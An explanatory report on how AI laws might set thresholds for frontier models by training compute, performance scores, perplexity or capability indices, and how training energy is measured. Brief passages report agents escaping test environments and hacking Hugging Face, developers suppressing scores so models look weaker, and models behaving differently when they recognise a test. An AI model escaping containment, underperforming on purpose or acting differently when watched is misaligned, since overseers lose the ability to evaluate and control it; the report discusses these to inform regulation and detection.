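For the first goal, the threshold has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. For the second, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would reach 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 if it kept up with that growth, but would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 if it followed a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. These figures are more than a hundred times apart, so a compromise figure could not serve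 both goals for long.

The EU's legal definition fits the first goal because it compares a model with "the most advanced models", a standard that rises over time. California's SB 53 fits the second goal better, even though its threshold is higher than the EU's. The law defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, such as more than $1 billion of damage, and a model that can cause such harm remains just as dangerous when better models appear.

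Another reason to raise a threshold is that society adapts. Erben and colleagues argue that a capability can become less risky as people build defences, sometimes with the help of other AI models. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is less of a threat once defenders have used similar models to find and fix them.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) notes, however, that defences such as stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years to put in place. At the measured rates, the compute needed for a dangerous capability could fall tenfold in two years. Adaptation therefore justifies a higher threshold only once there is evidence that the defences work. Test results are a more direct guide, and Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold if evaluations of the models above it consistently found minimal risk.

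Lowering a threshold to catch new, efficient models also brings in many older ones. At the end of 2023, according to Kumar and Manning, the database contained 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. A law could exclude models developed before a certain date, but Erben and colleagues think this would complicate the rules considerably. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

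### The advice to raise the EU's threshold

In their 2025 study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and would stretch the regulator's capacity to evaluate them. Under some aggressive projections, hundreds of models would cross 10^25 by 2026. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year, taking into account how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how fast efficiency is improving.

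If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles in six months, so each review would have to set a threshold that will still be suitable half a year later. Erben and colleagues also propose that the regulator publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall. Large training runs take two to six months, and the rules should not change unexpectedly during one.

The recommendation was based on the assumption that compute was growing faster than efficiency, with the caveat that the measurements were uncertain. That assumption looks weaker now. With a threshold of 10^26, the EU would no longer presume systemic risk for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Even by Kumar and Manning's forecast, which may be too high, a threshold of 10^26 would keep the number of new models within the target of 10 to 20 only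 until about 2026.

The European Commission could still designate capable models below 10^26 individually, but that would take up the staff time that the higher threshold was supposed to save. The provider bears the burden of proof for models above the threshold, and the Commission bears it for models below. This favours keeping the threshold at 10^25, because an authority with few staff and little inside information is better off when the provider has to make the case. But the Commission still has to assess each objection, so a low threshold saves it only part of the work.

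The advice on frequent reviews has held up better. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3.2-fold a year, a threshold set to capture that capability will be about 1.8 times too high after six months, when a half-yearly review could correct it, and about ten times too high after two years without a review. Erben and colleagues also lean towards a permanent expert body that assesses the threshold continuously. It could react faster than scheduled reviews, but developers would find it harder to plan. Minimum periods between changes would make planning easier.

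### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the United States, combined with a test of developer size. The rules would cover only developers that build models above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute in future, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might be needed.

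The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies these criteria would cover.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote the next day that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

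Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, when he said the 10^25 FLOP threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also said smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded ones. The reasoning is that some compliance costs are the same for everyone. If testing and reporting cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, and a company with $20 million would spend 25%.

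The hundredfold gap may hold for the very largest models, but it does not hold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models if, as McCandlish said, they took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models would have used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold, and may not have reached it. Some of them were at the frontier, and a threshold close to 10^27 would have missed them.

Sacks has a stronger point about cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. Many start-ups could afford that, so a law based on compute alone would cover some of them. But Anthropic's June criteria would exempt them until they reached $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the company's general approach in August, saying it tries "very hard" to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies (Fortune,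 2026).

This answers Sacks only if the final bill keeps the size conditions. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the company's framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The revenue condition rises with inflation but not with the growth of the AI market, so more companies will meet it over time. The proposal's scope provisions also leave unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's large model counts as developing one. If it does, the rules could cover many software companies that have high AI revenue or research spending but have never trained a large model from scratch.

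### Conditions on revenue and research spending

Exempting small firms makes the exact compute threshold less important. Legislators can then set it low enough to cover efficiently trained models without burdening start-ups. With a lower threshold, a large developer would not escape its duties by reducing a training run from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The drawback is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million, counting only the final run. A company could pay for ten such runs and still be about $300 million below Anthropic's research-spending condition. If it also had little revenue, the rules would not apply to it, but the lighter tier of duties in California's SB 53 would.

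A condition on research spending covers a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing yet, which a condition on revenue would miss. Research spending is harder to verify than revenue, however, because companies have some freedom to decide which costs count as research.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady without new legislation. For example, it could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far.

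A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would also stop covering some models that had not changed. Suppose the largest run has used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained with 10^26 is covered. If another developer completes a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and that model is no longer covered, although it is as capable as before. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the amount of compute itself or from a model's position relative to the frontier. If any model above a certain capability can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after larger models are trained.

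Erben and colleagues add that developers could not easily predict such a threshold and might time their disclosures to influence it. A company might announce a very large run to raise the threshold above its other models, or keep one secret so that its competitors stay covered. A threshold based on the overall trend in large runs would be harder for one company to manipulate. But if efficiency gains let developers make better models without using more compute, the threshold would not move, and newly capable models could remain below it.

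### Counting users

Training compute does not measure how widely people use a model. A model trained with little compute but built into millions of products could spread a single fault very widely, while a larger one that hardly anyone uses could do much less damage. The EU already considers user numbers when it regulates online platforms and when it designates AI models.

User numbers come too late to replace compute, though, because a model has no users during training. They also wouldn't help with dangerous behaviour before release, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Users of open models are hard to count too, because people can copy the models and run them on their own computers. User numbers therefore work best as an additional criterion, to cover widely used models that were trained with little compute.

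### Case-by-case designation and the power to update

Designation lets an authority correct errors in how a threshold classifies models without changing the threshold for everyone. Erben and colleagues would use designation instead of lowering the threshold when capabilities spread to smaller models.

Before a model can be designated, somebody has to notice it and gather evidence about it, and its provider has no systemic-risk duties in the meantime. A developer also cannot know in advance whether its model will be designated. Designation is therefore better suited to a few unusual models than to a whole generation of efficient ones. If many frontier models fall below the threshold, lowering it takes less work than designating them all.

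In comments on a draft report on AI policy for California, LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends combining compute thresholds with exemptions, tiered duties and evaluations of what models can do. It also suggests that legislators state the threshold's purpose in the law, provide for periodic reviews, and give a capable body the power and information to make changes. With a stated purpose, that body would know whether to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow or lower it as a given capability takes less compute to reach.

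The European Commission can already change its threshold, but only the legislature can change California's. If legislators took two years to act on a recommended change, the threshold could by then be out of date by a factor of ten.

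## Could a law measure performance directly?

A compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than how well the model performs. A law could use test results instead. The American order of 2026 already selects models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities, although participation is voluntary. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on how well their models predict text. Test scores are closer to what regulators care about than FLOP counts are. But a score depends heavily on how the tester runs the test, and a developer can often lower it on purpose.

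### Minimum, trigger and ceiling

A law could use a performance level as a minimum, a trigger or a ceiling. A minimum is a level that a model must reach, for instance in accuracy or in robustness, which is how well it copes with errors and unusual input. A trigger is a level above which extra duties apply. A ceiling is a level above which developers may not build or use a model, perhaps until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough.

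Minimum performance standards suit products with a single job. For general-purpose models, the European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required "appropriate levels of performance" without giving a figure. The final AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy only from high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, and also gives no figure.

An enforceable rule has to say much more. Suppose a law set a minimum for medical information. It would have to name:

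- the task, such as saying whether two drugs are safe to take together
- the test set, such as 1,000 unpublished questions that pharmacists have checked
- the score, such as 95% correct
- the conditions, such as one attempt per question at the settings ordinary users get
- the tools, such as no web search
- the tester, such as an accredited laboratory.

Changing any of these can change the result. A mediocre model might pass if it can search the web. Luck also plays a larger part in a shorter test. A model that is right 94% of the time would pass this test about 10% of the time, but with only 100 questions it would pass 44% of the time.

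The right test conditions also depend on the purpose of the test. For a minimum performance requirement, testers should use the settings that customers get. For a trigger or a ceiling on dangerous capabilities, they should give the model good tools and many attempts to find the most it can do, because a determined attacker would do the same.

### Perplexity

Perplexity avoids several of these choices because it needs no questions and no answer key. The tester runs the model over a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

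perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. If a better model gave the third token a probability of 0.4, the product would be 0.04 and the perplexity about 2.2. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. It is 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

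The result depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappiness" a probability of 0.1. One treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 10. The other splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, so its perplexity is 3.2. Both models predict the word equally well. A law that compared different developers' models would therefore have to measure loss per character or correct for the tokenizer in some other way.

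Lorica observes that perplexity remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But nobody can tell from a model's perplexity whether it has a particular skill. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A legislator who wanted to set the limit just short of the point where a dangerous skill appears would have to guess where that point was.

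### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's measurements, which companies normally keep secret. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

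These differences look tiny, but until recently OpenAI needed years to achieve them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, covering 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. At the new rate, a regulator that set a limit even slightly wrong would have little time to correct it.

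The acceleration may be partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports both points but doubts Ord is right.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed the idea for the whole industry. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies keep building smarter AI.

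Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limits should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman want the same rules for all developers so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

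Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, under which a developer that could not demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop. But a legislature could copy little of the proposal until somebody settles those three details.

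### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it reflects only pre-training.

His main evidence extends the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 to other models, setting OpenAI's published losses against scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

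| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

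Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A ceiling needs an upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that no permitted model is too capable. A lower bound is enough for a trigger, as long as the authority has another way to find models that reinforcement learning has made capable.

His second objection is that developers could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

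Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. Developers run reinforcement learning in environments, which are sets of tasks with rewards attached. Anthropic has several thousand environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that developers held back by a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

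These objections count against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they seem in the exchange. Kaplan wants to track loss together with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside companies and check the figures. His measures could be combined with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training before they use their most advanced internal models for AI research. California's SB 27 contains a similar waiting period.

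### How much a limit on perplexity would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much capability can grow when perplexity stays the same. He calculated the perplexity of the pre-trained model behind each of 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and that perplexity.

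At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is about 52% of the second, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov is unsure that the yearly rate would hold, particularly if a limit left post-training as the only way to improve models and companies put all their effort into it. Kaplan's figures support that caution. OpenAI's scores rose by 22 points at constant loss between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. That rise includes the effect of switching to reasoning models, which companies can do only once, but another new method could have a similar effect.

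Ivanov's work also partly addresses the concern that OpenAI had measured perplexity on code, which recent models are trained on more heavily. He repeated the analysis with web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of dataset made little difference to the result.

### How a capability index works

Both Kaplan and Ivanov rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), developed by Epoch AI. Anthropic used its own version of the index in evaluating its Claude Mythos Preview model. The index uses item response theory, which lets a tester combine benchmarks of different difficulty and estimate a model's score from whichever ones it has been tested on, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain.

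Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply results improve as capability rises. The expected result on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

If a model's capability, C, equals a benchmark's difficulty, D, the model is expected to get half the marks. With a slope, a, of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would get about 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and 27% on one with a difficulty of 160. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Two models can therefore receive comparable capability scores even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that results from other models link the benchmarks used.

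The formula also shows why an index must keep adding harder tests. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 140, a model at 170 would score 95% and one at 180 would score 98%. Faulty questions could easily hide a difference that small. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 175, the same two models would score 38% and 62%.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, holds the record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best score has been rising by about 16.6 points a year. Epoch AI also found that progress became almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If a legislator had set a threshold in 2023 by extending the earlier trend, models would have reached it much sooner than planned.

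### Drawing a legal line on the index

A law that referred to an ECI score would have to specify which version counts, because Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's internal one use different sets of benchmarks. The scores also have no natural unit. Epoch AI has described frontier progress as about 0.6 units a year, on a different scale from the one that gives scores like 174. And because the calculation fits all models and benchmarks together, adding a benchmark can shift the scores of older models. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold without changing, unless the law fixed its score at the time of testing.

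The law would also need a rule for uncertain results. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, the model could be on either side of it. The range is about seven points wide, which is about five months of progress at 16.6 points a year. An authority could act on the central estimate, or on the upper end of the range if it considered missing a model above the threshold worse than flagging one below it.

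Choosing the threshold is harder still. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to spend a quarter of their compute on safety once models reach 205 points. The argument starts from what may be the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that cost $3 billion to $6 billion when the best public model scored 169. The worst nuclear accident cost about $700 billion, which is about seven doublings more. If danger doubles with every five points, models would reach that level of danger 35 points later, at roughly 205.

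At the recent pace, models would go from a score of 174 to that line in a little under two years. But the doubling rule comes from a rough link between ECI scores and the length of tasks that models can complete, and ptd admits that applying it to danger is heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every ten points instead, the same reasoning would put the line at about 240.

A single score also averages over many skills. A model that was outstanding at designing pathogens but ordinary at everything else might score below the threshold, so a law aimed at a few severe dangers would need separate tests for them.

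An index may be more useful for adjusting other rules than as a threshold itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government measure capabilities with a score such as the ECI and use the results to decide what share of its compute each company must devote to safety and to serving customers. An error in the score would then make that share somewhat too high or too low, and the government could correct it later. Epoch AI also combines the ECI with data on training compute to estimate how much of the progress comes from better software, and a regulator could use that estimate to decide how far to move a compute threshold.

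Lifland and colleagues also discuss a ceiling on the capability of models that companies use for AI research. Their best guess at a workable version is a rule based on training date rather than capability, under which a company could use only models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. An authority can check a date far more easily than a capability score.

### The EU's studies of capability

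In the EU, the legal category already depends on a model's capability relative to the most advanced models, and compute only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. The AI Act provides for updating benchmarks and indicators as well as the compute threshold, as Erben and colleagues note, so the Commission could give test results a larger role without new legislation.

The Joint Research Centre has commissioned scientific work on how to do this. After an internal study in 2024 concluded that the questions needed more research, a pool of 15 outside experts worked on them from September 2024 to June 2025. Their work led to six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* covers the systemic-risk category, and *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* covers which models count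 as general-purpose. Another study proposes treating a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed, whereas the Commission's one-third rule is based on the compute used for the modification. The last two cover safety benchmarks and how many people a model reaches.

The collection's editors caution that many of these problems still have no widely accepted solution and that the studies do not represent the Commission's position. The Commission's 2025 guidelines kept compute as the first test for both general-purpose models and systemic risk. Erben and colleagues had recommended this because they consider compute the best available indicator of capability before a model is in use.

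Any test of high-impact capabilities has to compare models with the most advanced ones, so the threshold moves as those improve. Suppose a model qualified if it scored within ten points of the best on an index like the ECI. With the record at 174, every model from 164 upwards would qualify. When a new model reached 190, the threshold would rise to 180, and the former record holder would no longer qualify. The Commission would also need recent results for the leading models, including unreleased ones, or it would set the threshold too low.

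### Worn-out tests and leaked questions

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020, shows how a benchmark can stop distinguishing the best models from ordinary ones. Understanding AI traces the scores from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1's 90.2% in 2025. A legal trigger set at 85% would have picked out the best models in 2023, but also a great many ordinary ones two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without having memorised the wrong answers, and only models that had done so would have met a minimum of 95%. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

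SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, became obsolete faster. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

If a model has seen the test questions in training, a high score may show only that it memorized the answers. This can happen by accident, because developers train on large parts of the internet, where people post test questions. The problem is most harmful when the law sets a minimum score, because a model could pass without having the skill. When the score is used as a trigger or a ceiling, memorization leads the authority to overestimate the model.

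The usual remedies are to replace tests regularly and keep some secret. Lifland and colleagues want an index to include private benchmarks, which would make it harder to manipulate. A legislature could name the capability in the law and leave the choice of tests to an agency, which could retire an outdated benchmark without a new vote. Developers would then be less certain what the law requires, and the agency would have to publish enough about its method for a company to challenge a result.

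Text that appeared after a model's training data ended works as a secret test for perplexity, and Ivanov used only such text. OpenAI used its own private code, which other companies cannot have trained on but outsiders cannot examine. An authority could collect new text for each round of tests, although copyright would limit what it could share. Ivanov published his programs but not the text for that reason.

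### Effort, tools and timing

A model's score also depends on how long it may reason, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use, so two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it exceeds a legal threshold. A law can reduce this problem by fixing a budget for each task and a list of tools, but both go out of date as computation gets cheaper and tools improve. Testers could also report results for several budgets, say $1, $10 and $100 per task, to show the authority how much more a well-funded user could get out of the model.

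Perplexity largely avoids this difficulty because chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower it, according to overfeed.news. It therefore also does not measure any improvement a model gains by reasoning.

Test results also come late. By the time a model can be tested, a company may have spent heavily on it and begun using it internally. Forecasts help in part. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to predict how strong a model will be after pre-training, but the gains from reinforcement learning are harder to foresee. A law could therefore keep compute as an early trigger for security and notification duties, then require tests at set points during training and after every major update, since a company can keep improving a finished model for months.

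### Reasons to score low

A minimum score gives developers a reason to score as high as they can, while a trigger or ceiling gives them a reason to score low. Developers usually have to give up some capability to stay below a compute threshold, but they can get a low score without making the model less capable.

Perplexity is especially easy to inflate. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so the product in the formula is zero and the perplexity is infinite, however capable the model is. An inspector would notice this, but subtler changes could have a similar effect. A developer could also lower a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks by training it to refuse certain questions or get them wrong. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

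Many varied tests make it harder for a developer to hide a model's skills, because a model that fails only the tests that matter legally will look suspicious. Testers can also compare the results with the model's declared compute and with what paying customers achieve with it. If they have access to the parameters, they can briefly fine-tune the model to see whether a missing skill returns. A skill that the developer had only suppressed should return quickly.

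Measuring performance directly requires more access than a company normally gives outsiders. The auditors Kaplan proposes would work inside the companies and could examine models that nobody else can use. Lifland and colleagues propose letting third parties test internal models. The European Commission can already demand access for its own evaluations. California would need a stronger law than SB 53, such as AB 1, to rely on a performance threshold.

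## How is a model's energy use measured?

A model has no electricity meter of its own, and its chips share power supplies, cooling and networks with other equipment, so anyone who reports its energy use has to decide what to include. That choice can greatly affect the result. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google, 2025) compares two published measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one of about 0.28 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt and the other of about 1.7 Wh, six times as much.

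### Training: average power × time × PUE

The energy used to train a model is

energy = average power × time × PUE

Average power is the computing equipment's mean power draw, and time is how long it runs. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 20%. The formula uses an average because power varies during training. When tens of thousands of chips pause or restart together, a data centre's consumption can suddenly change by tens of megawatts, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

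Llama 3.1 405B, the model whose FLOP count was worked out earlier, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. The simplest estimate multiplies the two:

30.84 million hours × 700 W ≈ 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

This method assumes that every chip drew its maximum power throughout, and it counts only the chips' energy. Meta seems to have used much the same method for its published carbon figures. The copy of the model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* describes the 700 watts as peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", which suggests that cooling is included. But 700 watts is exactly the chip's rating, so no adjustment is visible. In the Hugging Face post *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, the user mrchrisadams pointed out that the paper Meta links to for its method appears to be about Google. The post also quotes Meta's paper on the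 earlier Llama 2, which says that its figures exclude cooling, networking and the rest of the server.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, analysed power measurements from whole servers, each containing eight H100 chips. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts, but during heavy training it drew about 7.7 kilowatts on average. That is roughly 963 watts per chip, well over the 700 watts that a chip-only estimate allows. Estimates based on server ratings were off by 27% to 37%.

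Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, took another route when they calculated the energy behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They measured the power of the chips, multiplied it by 1.74 to cover servers and other computing equipment, and then by a PUE of 1.2, the figure for their data centre. Llama's total depends heavily on which of these approaches is used:

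| What is counted | Power per chip | Energy for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at rated power | 700 W | 21.6 GWh |
| Whole servers at measured power | 963 W | 29.7 GWh |
| Whole servers at measured power, with a PUE of 1.2 | 1,155 W | 35.6 GWh |
| Chips at rated power × 1.74 × 1.2 | 1,462 W | 45.1 GWh |

The last figure is probably too high, because it applies the multipliers to the chip's rated power rather than its measured power. Meta's PUE may also be lower than 1.2. At 1.09, the average for Google's data centres, the third figure would fall to 32.4 GWh. Still, any reasonable estimate that includes servers and cooling is at least a third higher than the simple one.

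### Interruptions, experiments and failed runs

Running time can be as uncertain as power. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main run of the Swiss-trained model Apertus 70B used around 6 million GPU-hours, excluding model loading, failures and downtime. At the paper's assumed 560 watts per chip module, that would come to about 3.4 GWh. The paper's own estimate is 5 GWh, based on 4,096 chips running for 90 days, which the developers consider realistic once overheads are included.

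A developer also runs many experiments before the final training run, and some large runs fail. Building the Olmo 3 models took about 12.3 GWh, but the final runs used only 1.95 GWh of that. Morrison and colleagues' emissions figures imply that experiments and failed runs used about 8.3 GWh, and that generating synthetic training data used another 2 GWh. Development made up 82.2% of all GPU-hours, excluding those used to generate synthetic data.

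Development's share was lower for pre-training, at 68.5%, because the final runs are so large. It was above 90% in stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because each final run is short and developers try many versions first. An earlier study by the same group, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), covered simpler models and found that development had about half the impact of training.

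If development added half to Llama's 35.6 GWh, the total would be about 53 GWh. Using Olmo 3's share for pre-training, it would be about 113 GWh. Meta has not published the figures needed to calculate the actual total, and a company training a very large model may spend proportionally less on experiments than a research institute. But Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on company finances, that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three major AI companies. The European Commission excludes failed runs from its FLOP count, so an energy total that includes them covers far more work than the FLOP figure for the same model.

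### Why FLOP do not convert into energy at a fixed rate

A regulator can't convert a developer's FLOP count into kilowatt-hours at a single rate, because the rate varies with the model and with which equipment is counted. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour if only the chips are counted and 1.1 × 10^18 if servers and cooling are included. At those rates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 5.7 or 9.4 GWh. Training Apertus took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and an estimated 5 GWh, which would put the threshold at 7.4 GWh.

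The system boundary, meaning which equipment and activities are counted, explains only some of this variation. Energy per operation also varies, even on identical machines, mainly because chips draw power while idle. An idle H100 server draws 1.8 kilowatts, nearly a quarter of what it draws in heavy training.

Changing only the batch size cut the energy used to train an image classifier by about three quarters in an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, described in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024). Batch size is the number of images the model processes before each update of its parameters. On the same server, training took 26.8 hours and 123 kilowatt-hours with 512 images per batch, and 5.25 hours and 30 kilowatt-hours with 4,096. The arithmetic per image was the same, but the smaller batches left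 the chips waiting for data, so they were busy only 36% of the time. The run with larger batches drew more power on average, 5.8 kilowatts against 4.6, but used less energy because it finished much sooner.

Spreading work over more machines can also use more energy. In the data that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to a set standard took 3.4 kilowatt-hours on one server, 5.4 on eight and 12.1 on 64. The run took about half an hour on one server and about two minutes on 64. Because these runs are so short, startup may account for a larger share of the energy used than it would in a run of several months.

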